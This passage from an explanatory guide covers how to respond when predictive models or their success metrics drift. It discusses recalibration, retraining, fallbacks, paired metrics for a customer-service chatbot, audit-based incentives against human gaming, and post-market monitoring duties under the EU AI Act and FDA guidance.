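| The model ranks cases well, but its probabilities are too high or too low | Recalibrate |
| Old patterns no longer hold, and new labels are reliable | Retrain |
| Serious harm is likely before a repair is ready | Fall back to a simpler rule or to people |
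| The metric misses a known kind of failure | Add a second metric |
| The metric no longer tracks audited outcomes | Retire the metric |

Recalibration is the smallest change to the model. It adjusts the logarithm of the odds with two numbers, an intercept a and a slope b:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

If cases with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to have a 10% risk, setting the intercept a to −0.81 and the slope b to 1 corrects the predictions. The same correction changes a prediction of 50% to 31%. The ranking of cases doesn't change, so recalibration can't help a model that has started to confuse good borrowers with bad ones. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a review of tools for diabetic kidney disease, recommends setting thresholds in advance, adjusting the intercept and slope first, and then partially or fully retraining the model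 if necessary.

Retraining is a good response when the patterns in the data have really changed and good labels arrive quickly, as they did for Instacart and the French electricity forecasters. It is a poor response when the labels come from a decayed metric, or when users will adapt to each new rule, as with the lender whose model never stabilized despite refitting. The company should compare the old and new models on the same recently audited cases before switching.

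A fallback gives the company more time, but only if it has enough agents to handle the chats. Suppose the telecoms company's bot handles 50,000 chats a month, and 10% are about refunds. If a chat takes an agent 10 minutes, the company would need about six full-time agents to take over the refund chats, or about sixty if it switched off the bot. The company should decide in advance what will trigger the fallback and rehearse it, since agents who haven't handled refunds for a year may not know the current rules either.

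A second metric is most useful if different things make it go wrong. In the telecoms example, the company could track both closed chats and customers who don't contact it again within 30 days:

| | Closed without a human | No further contact in 30 days | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| Case A, a year later | 60% | 42% | 18 points |
| Case B, a year later | 82% | 42% | 40 points |

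In case A, the two metrics fall together, which suggests that the bot has got worse. In case B, they diverge, which suggests that at least one no longer measures what it used to. The company learns this before it has audited any chats. The comparison would fail if both metrics decayed in the same way, for instance if the company also made its phone number hard to find.

When a metric has lost its validity, the company should run it alongside its replacement before retiring it. The overlap should be long enough for delayed outcomes to arrive and include an audit sample to show that the new metric is better. In case B, the old metric might show 82% and its replacement 58%, when the audited figure is 57%. The company should show a break in the chart where the metric changes and explain it. Subtracting 24 points from all the old scores to make the chart continuous would make the early scores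 too low, because the old metric was only 4 points too high at launch. The company should also remove any bonus tied to the old metric, or staff will keep working towards it.

### Secret metrics and published ones

Keeping a metric secret makes it harder to game, as the Kenyan phone experiment showed. Rotating between several metrics has a similar effect, since nobody knows which one will count next month. But every metric in the rotation has to be valid, and frequent changes make it hard to see a trend unless one metric stays in use throughout.

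Secrecy also hurts honest people. A rejected borrower who doesn't know what counted can't correct a mistake or improve in a useful way, and outsiders can't test a formula they can't see, as happened with Google's flu queries. Secrecy also tends to become less effective as people work out the rule.

Random audits avoid much of this conflict, because a company can publish how they work without revealing which cases it will check. Suppose a contractor earns $2 for each closed chat, and the company audits 1% of chats and charges the contractor $300 for each audited chat that was closed dishonestly. The average penalty for a dishonest closure is $3, so cheating doesn't pay even if the contractor knows the rules. This depends on reviewers recognising most of the dishonest closures they check. If they caught only half, the average penalty would be $1.50 and cheating would pay again.

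A reasonable compromise is to publish the goal, the main factors and the reasons for each decision, but keep the exact thresholds and the choice of audited cases private. The case for openness is stronger when a decision seriously affects someone's life and the factors are hard to fake, as with a record of repaying loans, and weaker for spam filters.

### Legal duties to keep monitoring

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up a post-market monitoring system. They must follow a written plan to actively collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, and use the results to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring should be proportionate to the risk. High-risk uses include credit scoring and hiring, but the credit category excludes fraud detection, and an ordinary customer-service chatbot would not normally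 count.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Providers should confirm the date in force for their type of system.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. Its December 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans lets a manufacturer seek advance approval for specified updates, such as retraining, along with the tests each update must pass. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect and respond to drift, but the request created no new duties.

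The law leaves most technical choices to companies. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that American and European regulators stress continued monitoring but don't specify how to detect a fall in performance. It adds that many health systems lack the infrastructure and expertise to monitor models routinely. A provider could therefore write a plan that tracks only inputs and predictions, which would miss any change in the correct answers.
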